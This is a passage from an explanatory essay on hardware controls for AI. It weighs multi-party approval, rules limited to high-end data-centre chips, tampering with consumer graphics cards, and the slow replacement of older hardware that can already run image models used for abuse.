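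These conditions would make it harder for one government or company to misuse the system. They give less protection if the parties agree, as governments sometimes do about unpopular speech. Requiring several signatures also makes the system slower, which matters little for a yearly review but more for an urgent correction to a check that is blocking harmless work.

O'Gara and colleagues limit the intrusion differently, by aiming their mechanisms at the chips used for the most advanced AI. In 2023, high-end data-centre chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, so rules for them would leave nearly all other computing unaffected. That is a strong argument when the concern is a company training a dangerous new model on 100,000 chips. But the mechanisms would not cover a home computer with a gaming card, which can run the image models that people already use for abuse.

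Extending the rules to consumer cards would affect many more people, all of whom would have physical access to their cards. O'Gara and colleagues point out that most chip security protects the user from somebody else, whereas here the user may be the attacker. They distinguish attackers who fear discovery from those who do not. A person tampering with a card at home has little reason to fear discovery, since nobody will inspect it. Most such people lack the skill to defeat a well-designed chip, but some could follow published instructions or buy a card already altered by someone else.

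Even a perfect new chip would leave the existing ones in use. Gomes compares the transition to the phase-out of leaded petrol and ozone-damaging chemicals, in which governments set stricter rules for new products and accepted that old ones would remain for years. Gradual replacement suits pollution and the training of very large models, where the total amount matters and each old product that wears out helps. But abuse of a particular person requires only one working computer, and someone with an older graphics card and a downloaded copy of early Stable Diffusion can already run the model without anyone's permission.
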